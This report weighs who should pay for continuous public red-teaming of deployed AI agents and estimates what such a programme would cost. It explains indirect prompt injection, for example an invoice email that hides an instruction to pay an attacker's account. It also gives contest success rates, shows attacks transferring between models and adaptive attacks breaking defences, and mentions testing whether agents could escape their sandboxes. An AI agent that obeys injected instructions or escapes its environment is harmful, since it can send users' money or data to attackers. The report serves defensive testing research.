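# Who should pay for continuous public adversarial testing of deployed AI agents

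## What is continuous public adversarial testing of AI agents?

Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, means trying to make a system break its own rules so that its makers can find and fix its weaknesses. Security specialists have long done this to computer networks. AI companies now do it to their models, and members of the public have joined in through online contests with cash prizes. Continuous public adversarial testing would turn those contests into a permanent service in which outsiders attack the AI agents people use, all year, and anyone can read the results. Nobody yet runs such a service in full, but parts of it exist, and AI companies, governments and investors each pay for some of them.

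### An agent that reads email and sends money

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as email, a browser or a payment system, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. For example, a small business might connect an agent to its inbox and bank account and ask it to pay this month's invoices. The agent opens the emails, finds the amounts and account numbers, and makes the transfers. If the agent goes wrong, it can send the money to a stranger, whereas a chatbot would only give the owner a bad answer.

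One way to cause that is prompt injection, which is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives the owner's request, the business's rules and the contents of every email as text, and nothing reliably separates the parts it should obey from the parts it should only read. An attacker can therefore send an ordinary-looking invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a different account. The attacker doesn't need to break into the business's computers, and the owner may never see the instruction.

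Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, because the instruction sits in material the agent reads while doing its job. In a direct injection, the attacker talks to the agent, as a dishonest customer might do with a shop's support agent. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes indirect injection as a major security concern now that companies let agents browse the web and take actions for users.

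A tester first writes down a rule the agent must follow, for example that it must never pay an account its owner has not approved. The tester then sets up a harmless copy of the situation, with a fake inbox and a fake bank, and tries an attack. The tester should record which agent they attacked, the attack they used, what the agent did with its tools, and whether it broke the rule.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper by researchers at the AI security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies, describes a crowdsourced contest held in spring 2025. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a defined agent, simulated tools, a goal for the attacker and criteria for success. The rules forbade agents to leak confidential data, misuse tools, produce prohibited content or adopt harmful objectives. An AI judge ruled on each submission first, and government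 experts could review appeals that needed a closer look.

Such records are usually summarized by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent break a stated rule. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an attempt. In the 2025 contest, it was the number of violations divided by the number of user sessions. On its more recent contest pages, Gray Swan reports breaks per attempt and counts each user message as an attempt. If a tester sends an agent ten messages in one session and succeeds once, the success rate is 100% by session but 10% by message.

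### The four properties

Each word in "continuous public independent testing of deployed agents" rules out something weaker that already exists.

Continuous testing has no end date, and testers repeat it as agents and attacks change. A one-off challenge, with a closing date and a fixed prize fund, is a weaker form of testing. It can show that an email agent resisted the attacks people thought of in March, but by June the developer may have replaced the underlying model, and attackers will have had three months to devise new attacks.

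"Public" means that people outside the industry can take part in the testing and read the results. An exercise can allow one without the other, as one of the US exercises below did. The published results can leave out working attacks, which criminals could use. A customer of the email agent mostly needs to know what it failed at, how often, and how that compares with specific alternatives.

In this report, testing is independent when the developer (the company that makes the model or agent) controls neither the method nor the publication of results. Testing by an outside evaluator is therefore not independent if the developer picks the questions or can withhold the results. This definition leaves open whether a developer that funds testing also controls it.

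A deployed agent is one that customers or the public already use. Much of today's testing usefully examines a model before its release, but the business in the example uses a product that combines a model with particular instructions, filters, permissions and tools. The weakness may lie in any of these or in how they fit together.

### Gray Swan's Arena and its tracker

Gray Swan, a start-up based in Pittsburgh, runs the closest existing thing to a standing programme. In its first contest, in September and October 2024, 631 participants attacked 25 models for $40,000 in prizes. The company then launched the Arena, a platform it presented as a lasting way to test new models. In late 2026 it also had a public results site, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists safety results separately for each model measured.

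The tracker's front page puts several sets of totals close together, and they do not describe the same thing.

| Figures on the front page in early December 2026 | What they cover |
|---|---|
| 19 challenges, 8.5 million conversations, 147 models, over $1 million in prizes | All Arena challenges since September 2024 |
| 24 models, with break rates from 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt | One challenge, Hazard Hunt, held from November 16 to 27, 2026 |
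| 17 benchmarks, 78 model reports | Standardised tests that Gray Swan's own researchers write and run |
| 4,508 red teamers, 5.7 million attempts, 157,308 breaks, 26 models | Not labelled |

The unlabelled row is directly below the Hazard Hunt entry and probably belongs to it. The row lists 26 models, so it cannot be the total for the whole Arena, which has tested 147. But the Hazard Hunt entry lists 24 models, so it would be unwise to attribute the row's 5.7 million attempts to that contest.

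Developers provide much of the prize money. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sponsored the spring 2025 agent contest together with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs. Kahn names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI developer Reflection AI as sponsors of the $300,000 challenge that opened in October 2026, the Arena's largest so far. The money comes in large, irregular amounts. When Gray Swan put the Arena's total rewards at more than $350,000, almost half had come from the agent contest alone, which had a pool of $171,800.

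Gray Swan promises model builders in its sales material, *Test Safety at Scale*, that the Arena keeps running between their release cycles. This is partly true. The Arena has offered new practice challenges every Wednesday, without prize money, and the redesigned platform has beginners' challenges between the big competitions. But the heavily funded contests, which are the ones that pay skilled people to spend weeks on hard targets, still open and close on set dates. The tracker is steadier, since Gray Swan runs its benchmarks on each new model release. A standing programme would also retest an unchanged product when somebody invents a new attack.

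The Arena does well on participation. Kahn reports that the best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan advertises more than 23,000 participants, while Kahn puts the community at about 15,000, based on its chat channel. Individual contests have been much smaller. Almost 2,000 people entered the one in spring 2025, and 464 took part in a contest on indirect injection, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News* in March 2026. Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to do this work now that attacks on agents require more technical skill. Anyone who funds a permanent programme will have to pay to keep those people.

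Gray Swan says it publishes every result on the tracker, model by model. It keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in the data developers use to train new models.

Independence is less clear-cut. Gray Swan's staff write the benchmarks and publish the scores, and the site links to an independence policy. In the spring 2025 contest, the UK institute and its American counterpart, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), coordinated the judging, so the companies whose models were being tested did not. CAISI has continued to work with Gray Swan, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a joint paper with the company, the UK institute and several labs.

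But the developers Gray Swan ranks are among its customers. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that the company raised $40 million from investors and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its platform. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers labs private evaluations with findings they can cite when they release a model. The tracker's change log for December 2, 2026 mentions a credit to Meta on one benchmark, and results for a model version that carries the name of Gray Swan's own product, Cygnet. The company's income therefore depends on firms that a bad score could annoy, though none of this shows that a developer has altered a score.

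The Arena falls furthest short on deployed agents. Contestants in 2025 attacked anonymised agents with simulated tools, and some of the models had not yet been released. Fredrikson told Kahn that the public Arena uses versions of models with their guardrails on, inside simulated environments. Simulation sensibly keeps thousands of strangers from attacking a live payment system, but a contestant who tricks a simulated shopping agent learns more about the underlying model than about any particular shopping agent on the market. Much of the tracker also concerns other dangers, such as whether a model will help someone make a chemical weapon, and one of its 17 benchmarks covers indirect prompt injection.

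A second public ranking, unlike the first, is owned by a research nonprofit. FAR.AI, based in Berkeley, announced it in July 2026 in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It also ranks the safeguards of models rather than the finished agents that businesses deploy.

### Private testing and public pilots

Most outside testing of advanced AI is private. A developer gives an evaluator access to a model, often before release, and the evaluator checks particular claims about it. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the purpose is to provide additional evidence for claims about critical capabilities and safety measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a similar account and adds that outsiders can bring independent methods and expertise the developer lacks. Gray Swan also does private testing,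 in arenas where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models with the guardrails removed.

Private testers can see things that a public crowd cannot, and a confidential report gives the developer time to repair a flaw before attackers learn of it, though the developer also keeps considerable control. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026, including time to fix findings before publication. A short delay for repairs is normal good practice in security, but an assessment is less independent than an inspection when the developer also sets the agenda.

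Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid questions about the science and the field's independence. Aswad (2026) questions in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

Governments have tried more open testing. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe three public exercises from late 2024, all organised with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. They argue that the people who can do expert red teaming at scale mostly work for AI labs, while companies that build products on the labs' models may be unable or unwilling to test those models and instead trust that they are safe. A public body that recruits ordinary residents could fill part of that gap and give smaller firms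 testing they could not otherwise afford.

The first exercise was a pilot with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. Working online, they tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers.

The second took place at a security conference in October 2024, and its red teamers came from the top 30 scorers in the first. They attacked office software and other AI products that four companies had volunteered. A government agency in Singapore then ran an exercise on cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages, and data from the exercise helped build new tests.

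These pilots were more open than private testing, and a public body stood between the testers and the developers. They were also short, and mostly tested models' outputs rather than agents' use of tools. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the conference exercise found 139 new ways past the safeguards of AI systems, but the US government never released the study, reportedly for political reasons. A participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the team's report on the flaws never came out. So a programme can be independent of developers and still not make its results public, if the government backing it withholds them. Defining independence only as independence from developers is probably too narrow for deciding who should pay.

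Public testing also raises the question of whom it serves. For *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They ask, "Is the public an object being secured, or a resource being used?" A contest would be hard to defend as a public service if volunteers found flaws cheaply for a rich company and the public learned little.

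### Who might pay

Developers are the obvious candidates, since they make the models, profit from them and already sponsor prizes. Deployers, the organisations that put agents to work for their staff or customers, also have a reason to contribute. The small business with the email agent, for example, loses money when a payment goes to the wrong account. Taxpayers have already paid for some of this work through bodies such as NIST and the UK AI Security Institute. Donors could support nonprofit testers, and insurers that cover losses caused by agents could use regular evidence about which agents fail. Users could pay directly through a fee or indirectly through the price of the product, possibly without knowing the testing exists.

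## Why is a one-off challenge not enough?

Continuous testing is worth paying for only if it gives information that an occasional contest would not. The best evidence comes from two large public contests and a study of defences, all from 2025 and 2026. On balance, it favours continuous testing, though much of that testing could probably run without members of the public.

### Two contests and their results

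The earlier contest, the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break agents built on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, every model failed repeatedly in all 44 scenarios.

Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap was widest when the attacker wanted the agent to take a forbidden action with its tools (36.8% against 4.2%). This puts the small business at risk, because its email agent has to read what strangers send. The success rate per attempt was only about 3.4% (62,000 of 1.8 million), but a session can contain many attempts.

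These scores are now out of date. The organisers turned the best attacks into a benchmark, but by July 2026 Anthropic had stopped reporting it in the system cards (long safety reports) for its models. Its Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the benchmark was no longer useful for comparing them.

The second contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), dealt only with indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. The agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. An attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave its user no sign of it. Excluding exact duplicates, contestants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates differed widely between models.

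| Model | Developer | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.5% |

OpenAI's models were also among the harder ones to break. General ability was a poor predictor of how often a model broke. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but one broke nearly twice as often as the other. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

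Attackers had an easier task in the contest than they would in real life. They could see the agent's conversation with its user and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any extra filters around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent.

For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly linearly until the contest closed. Dziemian (2026) concludes from this in a Gray Swan blog post, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, that more effort always produces more successful attacks. That is true of the count, but the count includes many reused attacks. A contestant who adapted one working attack to ten scenarios added ten successes, and one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Contestants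 could still break every model on the last day, but they may have been running out of new ideas.

### Attacks that work on one model often work on others

After the 2025 contest, the organisers took attacks that had beaten one model and tried them on the rest. Attacks that beat a resistant model tended to beat weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou, one of the organisers, puts the share of attacks that transfer at 15% to 50%. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini.

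Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the 2026 contest against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that only attacks on something basic in how all these models follow instructions get past strong safety training. Contestants could also reuse a trick from one model on the next, which may have somewhat inflated the success rates on other models.

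Suppose the small business runs its email agent on a mid-ranking model that did reasonably well in a contest in March. In June, somebody finds an attack that breaks a stronger model from another company. The business's agent is now probably exposed too, although nobody has attacked it and its March score hasn't changed. A standing programme could try the new attack on every agent in its collection that same week.

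### Defences that pass a fixed test

Developers also put defences around their models, and the designers of these defences usually publish test scores. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, checked 12 of these defences. For most of them, the designers had reported attack success rates close to zero, typically against a fixed list of known attacks or a weak automated attacker.

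The researchers used attackers that adapt. Some were programs that repeatedly tried an attack and revised it based on how the system responded. The others were more than 500 people in an online contest. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For two defences that added instructions around untrusted text, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. For a model trained to resist injections, it rose from 2% to 96%. One filter held up better, but attacks still got past it 71% of the time.

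A fixed list of attacks misleads partly because it is short and because designers often build the defence with similar attacks in mind. A good score may mean only that the defence stops the attacks on the list. Nasr and colleagues say that the defences reporting near-zero attack success rates were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants 100%. This slightly overstates the humans' advantage, because it compares the pooled efforts of hundreds of people with those of one program. The automated attackers also had advantages, including generous computing power and, in some tests, access to the filter's confidence score, so a business should not expect 90% of real attacks to get through.

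The study didn't follow any defence over time, so it doesn't directly compare permanent testing with contests. But a contest score describes how a system did against particular attackers, who stop adapting when the contest closes. CAISI likewise argues that security evaluations must keep evolving because real adversaries tailor their methods to each target.

### How a small rate adds up

Suppose an attacker succeeds against the email agent in 0.5% of attempts, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the 2026 contest. If every attempt has the same chance, and the result of one tells us nothing about the next, then the chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one success is

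1 − 0.995ⁿ

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, an attacker is more likely than not to have succeeded by the 139th attempt. This is why Dziemian warns that 0.5% is not comfortably low for agents that may process thousands of outside messages a day. But nearly all of those messages are harmless, and the 0.5% applies to attacks by contestants who knew a great deal about their target. The calculation should instead use the number of serious attacks that reach the agent, which a contest cannot measure.

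The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not, partly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If half of an agent's tasks have a 1% chance of failing per attempt and the other half never fail, the average is 0.5%. After 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen task, the attacker has about a 50% chance of having succeeded at least once, while the formula gives 99.3%. Variation of this kind always makes the true probability lower than the formula's result.

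In two published tests, repeated attempts made attacks more likely to succeed, though by less than if each attempt had been independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 describes an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. Independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in 13.

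But attackers also learn from each failure, and once an attack works they can use it again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time. An attacker who starts with a 0.5% chance of success may therefore have about a 50% chance on the attempt after the first success.

The same problem arises when an attacker sends one email to many businesses. Suppose one attack in 100 works half the time against a popular agent and the other 99 never work. The average success rate is again 0.5%. An attacker who picks one of these attacks at random and sends it to 1,000 businesses that use the agent will most likely get nothing, but has a 1% chance of hijacking about 500 agents at once. The expected number of victims is five, the same as with independent attempts, but the risk is very different, which would matter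 a lot to an insurer, for instance.

Low attack success rates are also hard to measure. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test of 500 attempts has about a 61% chance of finding no successful attack. As agents improve, testers need more attempts to find one, and a short contest that finds none becomes weaker evidence that none exist.

### What changes after the contest closes

The best models have become much harder to break since 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic reported results from a Gray Swan benchmark that drew on recent contests. An attacker with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest rival, and between 24% and 53% against most others. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, attack success rates ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. That contest used different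 tasks and counted attempts by message, so its rates can't be compared with those from earlier contests.

A score from one month can go out of date in several ways, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the problem is on its way to being solved. Anthropic's two reports illustrate most of these ways.

An agent can change even when its main model stays the same. When a safety filter detects a possible cybersecurity risk in a request to Fable 5.1, it can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one automated test on coding tasks, the filter sent to the older model 95% of the requests that got a valid answer. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that the older model answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. The filter was meant to reduce cybersecurity risk but made the agent more vulnerable to these attacks, and a contest that tested Fable 5.1 alone would have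 missed this.

An agent's tools also affect how often attacks succeed. Without extra safeguards, 0.45% of attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in a coding test and 29.7% in a browser test. The tests used different attackers, so the browser explains only some of the gap. Still, a business that tests an agent that reads email and later lets it browse the web should not rely on the original score. Safeguards can matter even more than tools. In a browser test, 31.5% of attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded without extra safeguards, compared with 0.08% with Anthropic's strongest protections.

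Attacks improve even when the agent stays the same. Gray Swan built a stronger version of its automated attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it against Opus 5 in the same 40 coding scenarios as the old one. In the same month, the old attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against that model and the new one in 90.93%, or 18.21% with an additional layer that checks incoming text for injections. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios it was tested in, which a criminal could rarely do.

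Finally, developers can learn from the tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, but labs have still seen some of them, because the organisers of the 2026 contest gave each participating lab the successful attacks on its own models to help it improve its defences. That is a good use of the results, but it makes those attacks less useful as a test. Gray Swan also keeps adding new attacks. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. By September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the figure was 4.8%. The test conditions had also changed, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

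### The case for contests

A contest brings together skilled people, who are scarce, and gives them a reason to work hard for a few weeks. In the 2026 contest, the top 50 participants, about a tenth of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the activity, and each of the four most widely reusable families of attacks came from a single person. A programme that needed such people every week might get less work from each of them, or lose them altogether. A deadline and a large prize may be a better way to attract them.

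The attacks collected in a contest also stay useful for a while. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was not in the 2026 contest, but Dziemian and colleagues ran the saved attacks against it without recruiting a new crowd, and 16% worked, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers and others can inexpensively learn a good deal about whether an update has made an agent more vulnerable by testing it against a private set of old attacks.

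A set of attacks from a one-off contest gets stale. Anthropic stopped using the set from the 2025 contest after a little over a year. Such a set is also unfair to the models that contestants attacked directly, which look worse on it than models that weren't in the contest. Anthropic therefore leaves the targeted models out of its comparison, so some older models that customers may still be using no longer have a current score.

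The most serious objection, in my view of the evidence's weight, is automation.

OpenAI now trains a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026 GPT-Red's direct attacks worked about 0.05% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, while indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests worked 2.94% to 3.77% of the time across three versions of GPT-5.6. A program like this can attack every new version of an agent on the day it is released. Nasr and colleagues' finding that humans had an advantage dates from October 2025, and the jump in Gray Swan's results suggests automated attackers have improved a great deal since.

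Automated attackers still need people. Gray Swan's attacker draws on human insights as well as automated search, and people are still needed to come up with new kinds of attack. If a developer owns both the attacker and the target, it also decides how hard the test is, and outsiders cannot easily compare the results. VentureBeat reviewed the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that the companies differed in which injection tests they used.

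Automation therefore strengthens the case for permanent testing, because it makes daily testing practical, though it weakens the case for keeping a permanent crowd of human attackers. A sensible programme would run saved attacks and automated attackers all year, against old agents as well as new ones, and hold contests a few times a year to find attacks that these tests missed. Gray Swan is moving in this direction with recurring contests that feed its benchmarks. But Dziemian and colleagues say only that they will "endeavor" to provide quarterly updates, so a business that relies on the scores has no guarantee that the next round will take place.

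## What would a permanent programme cost?

A small permanent programme would cost about $1.9 million a year and a large one about $16 million, though careful design could bring the large one down to about $9 million. These totals depend on guesses about staffing and computing, and readers can substitute their own in the formula below.

Annual cost = P + (A × T × p) + (R × h × w) + F

- **P** is the prize money for the year.
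- **A** is the number of attempts, whether by people or by programs.
- **T** is the number of tokens the agent uses per attempt, and **p** is the average price of a token. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, and companies that sell access to models charge by the token.
- **R** is the number of reports that a person has to check, **h** is the hours each one takes, and **w** is the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time.
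- **F** is the fixed cost of staff, hosting, legal work and insurance, which stays much the same however many attempts people make.

The formula leaves out the cost of repairing the flaws, which falls on developers and deployers.

### Prizes

The 2025 agent contest's $171,800 prize pool came to about 10 cents for each of its 1.8 million attempts, or $2.77 for each of its 62,000 successes. Holding the same contest every month would cost about $2.1 million a year in prizes.

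Other contests have paid quite different rates. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) describes one in which 224 teams competed for $10,000 by attacking two small models.

| Contest | Prizes | Attempts | Prize money per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's first contest, 2024 | $40,000 | 100,000 | 40 cents |
| Microsoft's contest | $10,000 | 370,724 | 3 cents |
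| Agent contest, 2025 | $171,800 | 1.8 million | 10 cents |
| Indirect injection contest, 2026 | $40,000 | 271,588 | 15 cents |

Microsoft counted every submission against one level of its game as an attempt, while Dziemian and colleagues counted every chat with an agent. Each success in the 2026 contest cost $4.63. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million for 8.5 million conversations across all its challenges since 2024, or about 12 cents each, so 10 to 15 cents per conversation is a reasonable figure for planning.

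Organisers set the prize pool in advance, so the cost per attempt depends on how many people take part, and no one can order more attempts at that price.

Prizes are also cheap because most contestants earn nothing. In 2025 Gray Swan gave cash to 161 people, about 8% of those who entered, and the top ten also won fast-tracked job interviews at the company and the UK AI Security Institute. Gray Swan's rules for the Arena barred automated tools, so contestants had to write every attack by hand. If each attempt took two minutes, they put in 60,000 hours in total, or about 30 hours each. At $50 an hour, that labour would have cost $3 million, 17 times the prize pool.

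A permanent programme may not get so much free work. Fredrikson told Kahn that the Arena's community would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep people engaged. Prize pools have also grown. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025) offered $100,000 in cash and other prizes over six weeks, CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announced a $100,000 pool, and Gray Swan's October 2026 contest offered $300,000.

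Successes get more expensive as agents improve. If contestants made as many attempts per dollar as in 2025 but succeeded only 0.3% of the time, each success would cost about $32 in prizes. Developers also compete for the best people. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI will pay outside researchers up to nearly $172,000 for one exceptional critical flaw, about as much as the whole 2025 prize pool. Such a flaw is much rarer than a contest success, but someone who can find one has little reason to spend a month on contests.

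### Model use

Text that a model writes (output) costs more per token than text it reads (input), but agents read a lot. On each attempt, the agent reads its instructions, a description of its tools, the conversation so far and the attack. It reads all of this again each time a tool returns a result.

Suppose an attempt on an email agent uses 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, which is a guess for an agent that makes a few tool calls. At the late-2026 prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, one attempt against either company's top public model costs 24 cents, with 16 cents for input and 8 cents for output. The price of the cheapest model below comes from an earlier OpenAI price list.

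| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per attempt | Cost per attempt with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | 24 cents | 10 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 24 cents | 10 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | 6 cents | 2.6 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.3 cents | 0.1 cents |

Caching is a discount for text that the model has recently processed, and it applies when many requests begin with the same words, as they do in these contests. In the 2026 contest, the attack sat in the last part of a fixed conversation, so nearly everything before it was identical across attempts. The figures in the last column are based on 18,000 of the 20,000 input tokens coming from the cache, and they exclude the small charge for storing them.

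Requests that can wait are cheaper still. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight. Anthropic lets customers combine its caching and batch discounts. A programme could run its saved attacks overnight at these rates, but not live attacks by human contestants, who want an answer straight away.

Prices also change during a budget year. Claude Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than the version before it, while Google Cloud will double the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash on January 1, 2027, when an introductory offer ends. A programme that tests the models customers use also has to keep paying for older ones, some of which cost more than their replacements.

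The number of tokens per attempt is much less certain than the price per token. An agent that browses dozens of web pages could easily use ten times as many tokens as the email agent, which would raise the cost of an attempt on a top model to $2.40.

The cost of running models can grow quickly. In July and August 2026, two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and an outside researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating an incident. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The figure is for an investigation rather than a contest, so it can't be taken as the price of red teaming, but three people used more in under a month than the small programme below would spend on models in a year.

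### Human review and fixed costs

Automated judging saves more money than the prizes cost. In the 2026 contest, participants submitted 67,634 attempts for a ruling, and 8,648 passed. At 15 minutes each and $100 an hour, human review of the successes alone would have cost about $216,000, more than five times the prize pool. Reviewing all 67,634 would have cost $1.7 million. A programme can afford little human review beyond appeals and a sample of the other rulings.

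Staffing is the least certain figure in the budget, because organisers advertise their prize pools but not what they spend on staff. Staff have to write the scenarios, build the fake inboxes and banks, keep up with new versions of the agents, report flaws to developers and publish the results. Fredrikson told Kahn that Gray Swan also attacks its own simulated environments, with outside help, to see whether an agent could escape from them.

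Sponsors' employees have done some of this work without a fee. Twenty-two of the 31 people credited on the paper about the 2026 contest worked for AI developers or government institutes. A programme independent of developers would have to hire replacements for some of them.

Paying prizes internationally also takes legal work. The Arena excludes anyone under 18 and entrants from five countries, including Russia and Iran, so the organisers need a way to verify winners' identities.

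Theft is another potential cost. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that attackers stole one of METR's access keys and used it for three weeks. A developer had given METR the credits they used for free, but buying them would have cost about $600,000. A programme with keys to dozens of agents would be a tempting target, and should budget for security and probably insurance.

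### Two budgets

The small programme below runs a contest on the scale of the 2026 one every quarter. The large one repeats the 2025 contest every month. Both also run saved attacks against every agent once a week.

| Assumption | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Agents tested | 10 | 50 |
| Contests per year | 4, with $40,000 each | 12, with $171,800 each |
| Attempts by contestants | 1.1 million | 21.6 million |
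| Saved attacks | 2,700 | 10,000 |
| Attempts with saved attacks | 1.4 million | 26 million |
| Reports that a person checks | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Employees | 5 | 25 |
| Hosting, legal work and insurance | $250,000 | $1 million |

Half the attempts are against models that cost $8 and $40 per million tokens, and half against models that cost $2 and $10. An attempt costs 15 cents on average, without discounts. A human check takes half an hour at $100 an hour, and an employee costs $200,000 a year, including taxes and overheads. The numbers of attempts by contestants come from the two contests. The rest are guesses, although 2,700 is about the number of attacks that Dziemian and colleagues saved.

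| Annual cost | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes | $160,000 | $2.1 million |
| Model use | $375,000 | $7.1 million |
| Human review | $100,000 | $1.0 million |
| Fixed costs | $1,250,000 | $6.0 million |
| **Total** | **$1.9 million** | **$16.2 million** |

Fixed costs make up two-thirds of the small budget. In the large one, model use is the biggest item at 44%, followed by fixed costs at 37%. The prize pool is the figure that organisers publicise, but it accounts for only 8% of the small budget and 13% of the large one, so a sponsor who covers it pays for a small part of the programme.

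The large budget assumes that each of 12 contests a year would attract as many attempts as the 2025 contest did, which is optimistic given how few people can do this work. With fewer attempts, running the models would cost less, but the organisers would still owe the same prizes.

Each row in the next table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
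| None | $1.9 million | $16.2 million |
| Developers donate all model use | $1.5 million | $9.1 million |
| Caching covers 90% of input | $1.7 million | $12.1 million |
| Saved attacks run monthly, not weekly | $1.7 million | $13.2 million |
| Each attempt uses ten times the tokens | $5.3 million | $80.5 million |

Donated access to models would help the large programme far more than the small one. It would probably cost developers less than a cash gift of the same nominal value, since they normally sell access for more than it costs to provide. But the small programme would still need $1.5 million in cash, mostly for salaries, and either programme would have to pay for access if a developer withdrew its offer.

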